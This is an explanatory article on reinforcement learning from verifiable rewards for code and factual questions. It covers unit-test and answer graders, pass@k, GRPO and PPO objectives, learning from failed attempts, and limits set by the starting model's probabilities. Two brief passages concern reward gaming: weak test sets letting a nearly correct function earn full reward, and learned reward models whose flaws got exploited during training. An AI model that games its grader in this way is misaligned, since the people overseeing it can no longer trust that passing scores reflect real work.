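# Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards in code and question answering: how exploration shapes what a model learns

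## Training a language model on tasks a program can grade

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on its own attempts at tasks that a program can grade. The model writes an answer, the program checks it and computes a reward, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. The method suits coding problems, where the program can run the code, and questions with known answers, where it can compare the model's reply with the known answer. Kyars, in *What is RLVR?*, also lists mathematics, formal proofs, tool use and agent environments as sources of verifiable rewards.

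Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compares RLVR with the two other kinds of training that commonly follow pre-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers, and preference tuning uses scores from a second model trained to predict what people like. RLVR usually replaces that second model with a program that grades the answers. Most published experiments on how RLVR works use open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, or toy models trained from scratch, so their results may not hold for the strongest systems.

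### Sampling an attempt

A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its text. Given a problem x, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats until the response is complete. The probability of the whole response y is the product of the probabilities at each step:

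p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

An attempt is one complete response drawn this way, which most papers call a rollout. Two attempts at the same problem usually differ because each token is drawn at random.

A setting called temperature controls how much the model's sampled answers differ. Sampling at temperature T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If the only two possible tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, T = 1 leaves them unchanged, T = 0.5 makes the split about 99 to 1, and T = 2 makes it 75 to 25. As T approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token.

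The starting model is the checkpoint, or saved state, from which reinforcement learning begins. It can be a base model, which has only been pre-trained on a large body of text, or a model that developers have already fine-tuned. The choice tends to depend on the subject. For mathematics, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started from base models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They note that open coding projects typically start from fine-tuned models, because training directly from a base model is unstable and less effective for coding.

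### Grading code and grading facts

A grader is the program or judge that decides whether an attempt succeeded. For code, the usual grader is a set of unit tests, which pair inputs with the outputs a correct program must return. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems graded this way. In one problem, the model must write a function that adds up the odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting positions from zero. The function should return 12 for [5, 8, 7, 1], 9 for [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] and 0 for [30, 13, 24, 321].

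A model might make three attempts at this problem, each graded on those three lists. The first function does what the problem asks and passes. The second adds up everything in the even positions without checking whether the numbers are odd, so it correctly returns 12 and 9 on the first two lists but wrongly returns 54 on the last. The third crashes. Under the usual all-or-nothing rule, the first function gets a reward of 1 and the other two get 0, even though the second is nearly correct. If the tests had included only the first two lists, the second function would also have received full reward.

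Real test sets have had this weakness. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a function that should return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's version sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, a data type that does not keep order. It passed every original HumanEval test but failed on an input that Liu and colleagues added.

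For a factual question, the grader compares the reply with a reference answer. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues compiled at OpenAI and described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), includes the question "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", with the reference answer Michio Sugeno. An exact-match grader accepts the bare name but rejects a full sentence containing it. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) used a looser rule that accepts a reply if any part of it matches an accepted answer, so a reply that lists several candidates can pass. Wei and colleagues instead used a language model to compare the reply with the reference and label it "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". Under their instructions, a reply that names the right person alongside a wrong one is incorrect.

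The choice of grading rule has a large effect on training. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained the open model Llama-3.1-8B to answer factual questions. Its accuracy on one test set rose from 30.2% to only 32.1% when the reward required an exact match, and to 46.4% when a language model judged the meaning. Exact matching marked too many right answers wrong, so few answers earned a reward that training could reinforce. Because a judge model can also err, Yang and colleagues compared theirs with human annotators on 200 outputs. The two agreed 92% of the time, and the judge accepted nothing that the annotators had rejected.

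### Where the method came from

The name "reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's November 2024 paper on its open model family. The standard method at the time was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a learned reward model scores each response. The Tulu team replaced the reward model with a verification function that gave 10 points for a correct response and none for any other. They used it to train on roughly 30,000 mathematics and instruction-following prompts, starting from models that had already gone through preference tuning. The gains were modest. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6%, and the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. *Tulu 3* presents the idea as a simplification of earlier work, including methods that trained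 models on their own successful reasoning or used feedback from running code.

Two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a much larger effect in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company applied reinforcement learning to a base model without fine-tuning it first, using GRPO, an algorithm that compares attempts at the same problem. The model was rewarded for final answers that matched known ones, for code that passed test cases, and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 attempts apiece, sampled at temperature 1, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. On the 2024 problems of AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, the model's average single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen their flaws exploited in large-scale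 training.

By 2026 the method was common enough to have its own handbooks. Verma's, from July, covers training runs on one or a few graphics processors, a much smaller scale than DeepSeek's. Kyars's online book reached its first full version in September.

### Measuring success with pass@k

A single accuracy figure can hide whether a model solves a problem every time or only once in fifty attempts. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts.

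The obvious way to measure it is to draw k attempts per problem and see whether any succeeds, but the result varies a good deal from one draw to the next. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n of attempts per problem (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and averaged the following quantity over all problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. With 10 attempts, 1 of them correct, and k = 5, there are C(9, 5) = 126 ways to pick five wrong attempts and C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick any five. The estimate is therefore 1 − 126/252 = 0.5, which makes sense because the one correct attempt is as likely to be picked as left out. When k = 1, the estimator reduces to c/n, the plain success rate. Chen and colleagues show that estimates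 computed directly from the observed success rate are biased and too low on average. In this example, that method gives 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. Recent work on code, such as *CodeForge-MA* (2026), uses the same estimator as Chen and colleagues.

Scores at low k measure how reliably a model solves problems, while scores at high k measure whether it can reach a correct answer at all. Suppose one model solves half the problems on every attempt and never solves the other half. It scores 50% at both k = 1 and k = 100. A second model, with a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, scores 5% at k = 1 and over 99% at k = 100. Real models lie in between. OpenAI's Codex, the model in the HumanEval study, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% within a hundred.

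A high-k score can reflect luck as well as ability. Yue and colleagues point out that even random tokens would eventually produce a solution if k were astronomically large, so the score is meaningful only when k is a number of attempts someone could actually run, such as 128 or 1,024. Passing every unit test by luck is close to impossible, but a mathematics attempt can reach the right number through wrong reasoning. Factual questions can be even easier to guess. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) reports that models could often guess relations such as nationality from a person's name, and that they tended to fall back on the most common answer, such as "red" for a colour. A few hundred attempts at such a question may cover the plausible answers.

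Temperature also affects the score. Chen and colleagues found that a Codex model with 679 million parameters scored best at a temperature of 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, since varied attempts help when only one of them has to succeed.

Seven test sets recur in the research. Three are for code:

- LiveCodeBench, by Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LiveCodeBench*, collects contest problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and CodeForces with their release dates, so that testers can use only problems newer than a model's training data.
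- HumanEval+ keeps the 164 HumanEval problems but raises the average number of tests per problem from 9.6 to 764. Liu and colleagues built it, and pass@k scores fell by as much as 19 to 29% under the stricter tests.
- MBPP+ does the same for a set of short Python exercises at beginner level. The original has three tests per problem, and the extended version about 35 times as many, according to *DolphCoder* (2024).

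The other four hold factual questions. In the experiments that matter here researchers use them "closed-book", meaning that the model answers from memory with no documents to consult:

- Natural Questions consists of real Google search queries with answers from Wikipedia, about 307,000 of them for training, by the count in *PiCA* (2026).
- TriviaQA, by Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, has 95,000 question-answer pairs that trivia enthusiasts wrote.
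- PopQA has 14,000 questions, generated from the Wikidata database, many of them about little-known people and things.
- SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, each with one indisputable answer, which its makers selected for being hard for GPT-4. A cleaned version of 1,000 questions, SimpleQA Verified, is also in use, for example in *Thomson* (2026).

Smaller models still miss many questions in Natural Questions and TriviaQA, which Wei and colleagues considered too easy for the leading models of 2024. Before any reinforcement learning, the Llama-3.1-8B model of Yang and colleagues correctly answered 64% of TriviaQA, 30% of Natural Questions, 24% of PopQA and 5% of SimpleQA.

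### Exploration when the actions are words

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives rewards. It has to balance exploitation, taking the action that has worked best so far, against exploration, trying another action to learn what reward it gives. The textbook example is a gambler choosing between two slot machines. If the gambler tries each machine once, wins only on the worse one, and then keeps playing it, they will never discover that the other is better. A simple remedy is to choose a machine at random on, say, one play in ten. Random choices can work because there are few options. An Atari game has at most 18 joystick actions, and a Go board has 361 points.

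There are too many possible token sequences to search at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible sequences of 50 tokens, and almost none of them is a working function. In RLVR, the model explores mainly by sampling from its own distribution, so exploration here means sampling varied or unlikely attempts, which can turn up behaviour worth reinforcing. Pre-training has already shaped that distribution. Without it, a prompt for a Python function would not reliably yield Python, and the grader would almost never have a success to reward. Pre-training also determines which solutions are common and which are rare when RLVR begins.

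Pass rates vary widely across HumanEval problems. A 12-billion-parameter Codex passed the tests on 90% of attempts at adding one to every number in a list, 17% at summing the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.5% at decoding a scrambled string. If training had drawn 16 attempts at each problem, as DeepSeek did, at least one success would be almost certain for the first problem and about 95% likely for the second. For the string decoder the chance would be only about 8%, so most batches would contain no success to reinforce.

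A higher temperature flattens the model's output distribution, so the model samples rarer attempts more often, but too high a temperature can make the text incoherent. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 in a later stage of training for this reason.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a locked chest. An agent has learned from thousands of games that a key opens the chest, but in a few games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. If the agent keeps using the key, it never tries the hammer, so the hammer never earns a reward. A language model rarely gives any response a probability of exactly zero, so for a language model "never" means not within the number of attempts a training run allows. Yue and colleagues asked whether RLVR gives models new abilities or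 only makes better use of those they already had, and researchers still dispute the answer. The dispute rests on the simpler question of whether a model can learn what it never tries.

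## How a group of attempts becomes a change in the model

An update in RLVR starts from a group, a set of graded attempts at the same problem. A formula converts their rewards into advantages, which an optimizer uses to adjust the model's parameters so that some tokens become more likely and others less. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a year before DeepSeek-R1, which used the same algorithm. In the 2024 paper, training a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 64 attempts per question raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 82.9% to 88.2%.

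### The policy gradient

Training aims to raise the expected reward, the average over problems and over all the attempts the model might make. Let π_θ(y | x) stand for the probability that the model gives response y to problem x, where θ is the full set of the model's adjustable parameters. (The letter p will stand for a success rate.) The quantity to maximise is

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)]

where R is the reward and E is the average over problems x and responses y sampled from the model. When R is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, J is simply the model's single-attempt success rate, as Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping*.

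No formula links a small change in θ to a unit test's verdict, because the test is a separate program that returns only pass or fail. The policy gradient gets around this. It needs only the effect of θ on the probability of each attempt:

∇J(θ) = E[A(x, y) ∇ log π_θ(y | x)]

The gradient ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is the direction in which a small change to θ increases the log-probability of attempt y fastest. The advantage A is the attempt's reward minus a baseline. A positive advantage moves θ in the gradient's direction, making the attempt more likely, and a negative one moves θ the opposite way. The probability of an attempt is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum and the gradient has one term per token.

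Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise in the estimated update without changing its average direction. The direction stays the same because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so raising some lowers others, and ∇ log π_θ averages to zero over the model's own attempts. The baseline does change what each attempt contributes. With rewards of 0 and 1, a failed attempt contributes nothing if there is no baseline, but a baseline between 0 and 1 gives it a negative advantage, which makes its tokens less likely.

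### Comparing attempts within a group

GRPO takes its baseline from the other attempts at the same problem. For a group of G attempts with rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (R_i − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the HumanEval problem of adding up the odd numbers in even positions, and one passes the tests. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125. The success is 0.875 above the mean and each failure is 0.125 below it, so the standard deviation is √((0.875² + 7 × 0.125²)/8), or about 0.331. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives the success an advantage of +2.65 and each failure an advantage of −0.38, and the eight advantages add up to zero.

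If four of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has an advantage of −1. If seven succeed, each success has an advantage of +0.38 and the one failure has an advantage of −2.65. The rarer outcome in a group always has the larger advantage per attempt, in magnitude.

Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. In the one successful function, +2.65 goes to the test for odd numbers, the variable names and any needless comment alike, because the grader scores only whether the whole function passed.

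Dividing by the standard deviation affects how strongly training responds to rare successes. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, for rewards of 0 and 1, one GRPO step on a problem equals the group's standard deviation times a contrast, which is the average gradient of the successful attempts minus that of the failed ones. If the contrast is the same size, a group with one success in eight moves the model about two thirds as far as an evenly split group (0.331/0.5). A variant called Dr. GRPO skips the division, so the step scales with the square of the standard deviation and that figure falls to 44%. In the worked example, the advantages would shrink to +0.875 and −0.125, about a third of their size, which is consistent with the factor of nearly 3 that *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives for groups of eight.

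Bay and Yearick also simulated 6,000 problems, each reduced to a single adjustable success rate, for 150 steps. The hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it. The simulation involved no language model, so it shows the effect of the formula alone.

### The clipped objective and PPO

Sampling attempts is expensive, so training often makes several updates from one batch. After the first of them, the model is no longer quite the one that produced the attempts. GRPO corrects for the difference and limits how far a batch can push the model by maximising

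J_GRPO(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ { min( rᵢₜ Aᵢ, clip(rᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Aᵢ ) − β KL } ]

- Σᵢ adds up over the G attempts in the group and Σₜ over the tokens of an attempt. |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in attempt i.
- rᵢₜ is the probability ratio, the current model's probability for token t of attempt i divided by the probability that the sampling model gave it. It equals 1 until the first update.
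- clip(rᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε) replaces any ratio below 1−ε with 1−ε and any ratio above 1+ε with 1+ε. A common value of ε is 0.2.
- KL measures how far the current model has moved from a reference model, often the starting model, and β sets the weight of this penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04.

A token from the successful attempt has an advantage of 2.65, and ε = 0.2. Once its ratio passes 1.2, the clipped term stays at 1.2 × 2.65 = 3.18, so the objective gains nothing from making the token still more likely. For a token from a failed attempt, the gain from making it less likely stops once the ratio falls below 0.8. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms handles cases where an update has moved a token the wrong way. If the successful token's ratio has dropped to 0.7, the unclipped term (1.86) is smaller than the clipped one (2.12), so the objective uses the unclipped term and the gradient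 still pushes the token's probability back up. The clip is not a hard limit, since updates driven by other tokens can still carry a ratio past 1.2. It also allows a rare token a smaller absolute increase before the gain stops, because a token at 1% reaches the clip at 1.2%, while one at 50% reaches it at 60%.

The clip comes from PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a general reinforcement learning algorithm described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO differs from GRPO mainly in its baseline. PPO trains a second model, the value model, to predict the reward from each point in the response, and measures each token's advantage against that prediction. Tokens in the same attempt can therefore receive different advantages. *DeepSeekMath* drops the value model because it is typically about as large as the model being trained, and because it is hard to make accurate at every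 token when the only reward comes at the end. PPO for language models usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO puts it directly in the objective.

Later variants change several of these parts. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes one popular variant, DAPO, which sets separate lower and upper clip limits and weights every token in the group equally. DAPO also drops the KL penalty to encourage exploration and uses only groups with at least one success and one failure.

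### Groups with nothing to compare

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the group mean and the standard deviation is zero. Software typically adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, so every advantage is zero. Such a group adds nothing to the update except the KL penalty, if there is one.

The chance of a mixed group follows from the success rate p on the problem. The model samples each attempt separately, so all G attempts succeed with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1−p)^G. The rest of the groups are mixed:

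P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1−p)^G

| Success rate p | No success in 8 | 8 successes in 8 | Mixed, G = 8 | Mixed, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.2% | about 0% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | about 0% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 0.05 | 66.3% | about 0% | 33.7% | 56.0% |
| 0.083 | 50.0% | about 0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| 0.25 | 10.0% | about 0% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% | about 100% |
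| 0.9 | about 0% | 43.0% | 57.0% | 81.5% |
| 0.99 | about 0% | 92.3% | 7.7% | 14.9% |

When p falls to 1 − 0.5^(1/8), or about 0.083, half of all groups of eight contain no success. At p = 0.001, more than 99 groups in 100 produce no change in the model. The formula is symmetric, but losing these groups matters more when p is low, because the model has far more room to improve on a problem it solves 1% of the time than on one it solves 99% of the time.

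Real problem sets contain many problems that a model almost always or almost never solves. Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, records how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. Bay and Yearick calculated from these records that 44% of groups of eight attempts and 17% of groups of 64 would have identical rewards. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%, so the formula describes these data well.

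Training logs show similar shares. Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Where Groups Split*, trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics with groups of eight, and only 45.8% of the groups were mixed. In a run on MATH, a set of competition problems, *EP-GRPO* (2026) recorded groups with identical rewards in about 59% of 16,882 training steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late, as expected if the model comes to solve more problems on every attempt. When every attempt fails instead, the share of groups without a gradient can be even higher. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports 85% at the worst point of training.

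DAPO discards such groups and samples again. Ellison and colleagues tested this rule on the same Qwen3 model, and average accuracy on six mathematics test sets rose from 37.7% to 38.5%, but each update required generating 1.48 times as many groups. They got better results by using a short trial run to find problems that the model had begun to solve but that were not yet easy, then sampling those more often in the main run. The share of mixed groups rose to 60.7% and accuracy to 39.5%. Neither method lets the model learn from a group in which every attempt failed. Other methods do, for instance by penalizing some failures more than others, as Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*.

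### What failed attempts teach

When a group contains both successes and failures, the two carry equal total weight. The failures' effect is less obvious, because a failure rules out one response without identifying a better one.

At each token choice, a model assigns every possible next token a raw score, its logit, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. For an attempt with advantage A, the policy gradient changes the sampled token's logit in proportion to A × (1 − π), where π is that token's probability, and each other token's logit in proportion to −A × π_v, where π_v is that other token's probability. When A is negative, the sampled token's logit falls and all the others rise, with the largest increases for those that were already most likely.

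Suppose the model is writing the odd-number function and has reached "if n % 2 ==", where the correct continuation is 1. It assigns a probability of 60% to 0, 30% to 1 and 10% to 2. The table shows the result of each of two exaggerated steps. The first uses an advantage of −1 for a failed attempt that chose 0, and the second uses an advantage of +1 for a successful attempt that chose 1.

| Next token | Before | After suppressing a failure with 0 | After reinforcing a success with 1 |
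|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 44% | 32% |
| 1 | 30% | 44% | 59% |
| 2 | 10% | 12% | 9% |

Suppressing the failure raised the correct token from 30% to 44%, even though no attempt had sampled it. It also raised the other wrong token, because the lost probability goes to the alternatives according to the probabilities they already had. A token that started at one in a million would stay at about one in a million. In a real model, the tokens also share parameters, so an update at one point in a text changes probabilities elsewhere.

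Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) derived these directions using a simplified loss in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, then tested the effects of successes and failures separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, with eight attempts per problem. One run used only successes, another used only failures, and another used both but gave successes a tenth of their usual weight.

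| Training signal | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Successes only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Failures only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both, successes at one tenth | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

Learning only from failures produced most of the gain at pass@1 and left pass@256 on MATH unchanged. Learning only from successes lowered that pass@256 score by 5.7 points. That model became more reliable on many problems but lost the ability to solve others. The AIME results at pass@256 are less trustworthy because the set has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

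Part of the explanation is that suppression stops once the model no longer makes the mistake, whereas reinforcing successes continues to concentrate probability on attempts that already work. The factor 1 − π also means that if the model is almost certain of a token, such as a bracket or part of a function header, the token's probability barely changes when it appears in a failed attempt.

The result depends on a starting model whose next-best guesses are good. If those guesses were also wrong, suppressing the first choice would mostly replace one error with another. Zhu and colleagues describe the method as refining existing knowledge rather than adding new behaviour. They ran the same comparison on Qwen3-4B with its built-in reasoning mode switched off, so the ability was present but unused. Training on failures alone raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scored with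 the mode on, while training on successes alone brought no improvement. Both models belong to the Qwen family, which is strong at mathematics.

### Rejection fine-tuning and what it copies

Rejection fine-tuning discards the failed attempts and raises the probability of every token in the successful ones, exactly as if people had written them as examples. In the simplest form, all attempts come from the starting model. In the online form, the current model keeps producing new attempts, which makes the method closely related to the successes-only training that Zhu and colleagues tested.

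*DeepSeekMath* compared these methods on a 1.3-billion-parameter model. The online form matched the simple one early in training and clearly outperformed it later, when the model had changed enough that its new attempts differed from the old ones. GRPO did better still. However, GRPO in that experiment used graded scores from a learned reward model, while rejection fine-tuning treated all correct answers alike, so GRPO's advantage can't be attributed to learning from failures alone.

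In theory, the two methods start out in the same direction. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) show in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* that with unlimited samples and a very small step, the gradient of online rejection fine-tuning is the policy gradient divided by the success rate. The methods diverge in real training, which uses small groups and many steps.

Abdulsalam and colleagues explain the difference through features, meaning any pattern that an attempt either contains or lacks, such as a particular line of code. Suppose n of the G attempts in a group succeed, k⁺ of the successes contain the feature, and k⁻ of the failures contain it. For a mixed group, adding up the GRPO advantages of all attempts with the feature gives

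√(n(G−n)) × (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G−n))

The square root is always positive, so the sign of the bracket determines the direction of the change. GRPO reinforces a feature that is more common among successes than failures and discourages one that is less common. Rejection fine-tuning uses only k⁺/n, the share of successes that contain the feature.

In one example, two of eight attempts at the odd-number problem succeed. Both successes and one failure check whether each number is odd. One success and five failures also wrap the code in an error handler that returns 0 on any error, which does not help pass the tests. For the oddness check, the bracket is 2/2 − 1/6 = +0.83, so GRPO makes the check more likely. For the error handler, it is 1/2 − 5/6 = −0.33, so GRPO makes the handler less likely even though one successful attempt contained it. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to copy the handler as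 much as the check in that attempt, because the attempt as a whole passed.

The argument shows only which way training pushes the model, and leaves out clipping, the KL penalty and differences between tokens. But it fits what Abdulsalam and colleagues observed in a toy symbol-rewriting task, where rejection fine-tuning produced many more invalid steps than GRPO.

The comparison is weakest when success is rarest. If only one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, k⁺/n is 1 for every feature of that attempt, and the bracket becomes 1 − k⁻/7, which is never negative. GRPO then gives no push to the features that all seven failures share, and its strongest push to those that none of them has. A quirk found only in the successful attempt therefore gains as much as the step that solved the problem. The two can be separated only by further groups in which one appears without the other.

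## Why training cannot directly reinforce what is never sampled

A GRPO update adds up one term for each attempt in the group. Leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, the estimated gradient for one problem is

ĝ = (1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π_θ(yᵢ | x)

where y₁ to y_G are the attempts that the model actually made. A correct function that is not among them has no term in the sum. The grader never ran it, so the update would be the same whether or not it passes the tests. Its probability can still change as a by-product of updates to other attempts, as in the earlier example where suppressing a wrong token also raised the correct one.

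Sampling more attempts weakens this limit but does not remove it. With unlimited attempts, the gradient estimate becomes the exact policy gradient, which weights each response by its probability. Suppose the model had one adjustable score for each whole response, and only one response, with probability p, were correct. The exact gradient for that response's score would be p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, about 0.0001 at p = 1 in 10,000, and zero at p = 0. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which would raise the gradient at p = 1 in 10,000 to about 0.01, but the gradient for a response with zero probability would still be zero.

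### The optimum under a KL penalty

The KL penalty ties the trained model to the starting model in a second way. Let q(y | x) be the starting model's probability for response y, and use the starting model as the reference. For one problem, with a plain reward of 0 or 1 and a penalty of strength β, training tries to maximise

Σ_y π(y | x) R(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ q)

where KL(π ‖ q) = Σ_y π(y | x) log(π(y | x) / q(y | x)). If π can be any distribution over responses, the solution has a simple form:

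π*(y | x) = q(y | x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see that this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives R = β log(π*/q) + β log Z. Putting this back into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at π = π*.

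A response with q = 0 has π* = 0, whatever its reward. Every correct response gains the same factor, exp(1/β), before the rescaling, so the odds of success grow by exactly that factor. If p is the starting success rate and p* the rate at the optimum, then

p* / (1 − p*) = exp(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

At β = 0.1, the odds of success rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,026. A success rate of 1 in 10,000 rises to 69%, because its odds increase from about 0.0001 to 2.2. A rate of 10⁻¹² rises to 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, or about one success in 45 million attempts.

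| Starting success rate | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 | Optimum, β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.7% | 99.6% | about 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 69% | about 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 2.2% | about 100% |
| 10⁻¹² | about 0% | about 0% | 6.7% |

The last column uses the value of β from *DeepSeekMath*. The size of the penalty therefore strongly affects how rare a success can be and still matter at the optimum. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025; revised February 2026) also works out the limit as β approaches zero. Wrong responses disappear and correct ones keep their relative proportions, so a correct function that was 100 times as likely as another correct one stays that way.

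The table assumes that the reward enters the objective unchanged, whereas GRPO first divides by the standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derives the optimum for that case, without clipping. In each round, the odds of success equal the starting model's odds multiplied by

exp(1 / (β √(p(1 − p) + c)))

where p is the success rate in the previous round and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With β = 0.1, p = 1 in 10,000 and a negligible c, the exponent is about 1,000 instead of 10, and a single round would bring the success rate close to 100%. With c = 10⁻⁵, the same is true of a starting rate of 10⁻¹². The theorem requires only that the starting rate be above zero.

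These results are exact for the best possible distribution, and they assume that each round finds it using the true success rate. A real run has to estimate everything from its attempts. If the success rate is 10⁻¹², the 5.3 million attempts DeepSeek drew for R1 would have about a 1 in 190,000 chance of containing even one success. Such a run would almost certainly never begin the improvement the formula describes.

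### Empirical support

An ordinary language model never gives a response a probability of exactly zero. It turns the raw scores z into next-token probabilities with the softmax function,

π(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

and the exponential of any finite number is positive. The probability of a whole response is a product of such numbers, so it is positive too. Exact zeros arise only outside the softmax, for example when the sampling software discards the least likely tokens at each step.

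Wu and colleagues state a theorem that if a correct response starts with zero probability, training a model on its own attempts cannot raise that probability. They acknowledge that this starting point rarely occurs in practice. In their proof, they also infer that the response's probability stays at zero because the response contributes no gradient. This does not necessarily follow when updates from other responses change the same parameters.

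Probabilities can still be too small to matter. If a solution has 20 tokens and the model gives each of them a 10% chance, the solution as a whole has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Wu and colleagues therefore replace zero with a small threshold ε. The empirical support of a model q on a problem x is the set of correct completions that it produces with a probability above the threshold:

supp_ε(q) = { y ∈ C : q(y | x) > ε }

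Here C is the set of correct completions, and different lines of reasoning that reach the same verified answer count as one completion. For a factual question with a single accepted answer, the empirical support either contains that answer or is empty.

The threshold comes from the number of samples. A completion with probability p is missing from all k samples with probability (1 − p)^k, which is at most e^(−pk). If a completion does not appear in k samples, then with confidence 1 − ζ its probability is at most

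ε = −log(ζ) / k

For 95% confidence, ζ is 0.05 and the threshold is about 3/k. With the 8,192 samples per problem that Wu and colleagues used for some mathematics tests, the threshold is about 0.037%. With 16 samples, the group size DeepSeek used, it is almost 19%.

A completion below the threshold can still be sampled. One with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is outside the empirical support at k = 8,192, yet it has a 56% chance of appearing at least once in that many samples. In the KL example with β = 0.1, its probability would rise to 69% at the optimum. Empirical support therefore describes what a model can be relied on to produce within a stated number of samples, and a larger number lowers the threshold.

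### Coverage theorems

Several theorems link the starting model's probabilities to the cost of learning. They use the word coverage for how much probability the starting model gives to good responses. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with a coverage coefficient, the largest factor by which the KL-regularised optimum raises any response:

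C_cov = max over x and y of π*(y | x) / q(y | x)

A large coefficient means poor coverage. In the example with β = 0.1 and a single correct response with probability 1 in 10,000, the coefficient is about 6,900, comparable to the 10,000 attempts needed on average to sample that response once. The coefficient cannot exceed exp(1/β), which is 22,026 in this example, because the optimal policy never multiplies a response's probability by more than that.

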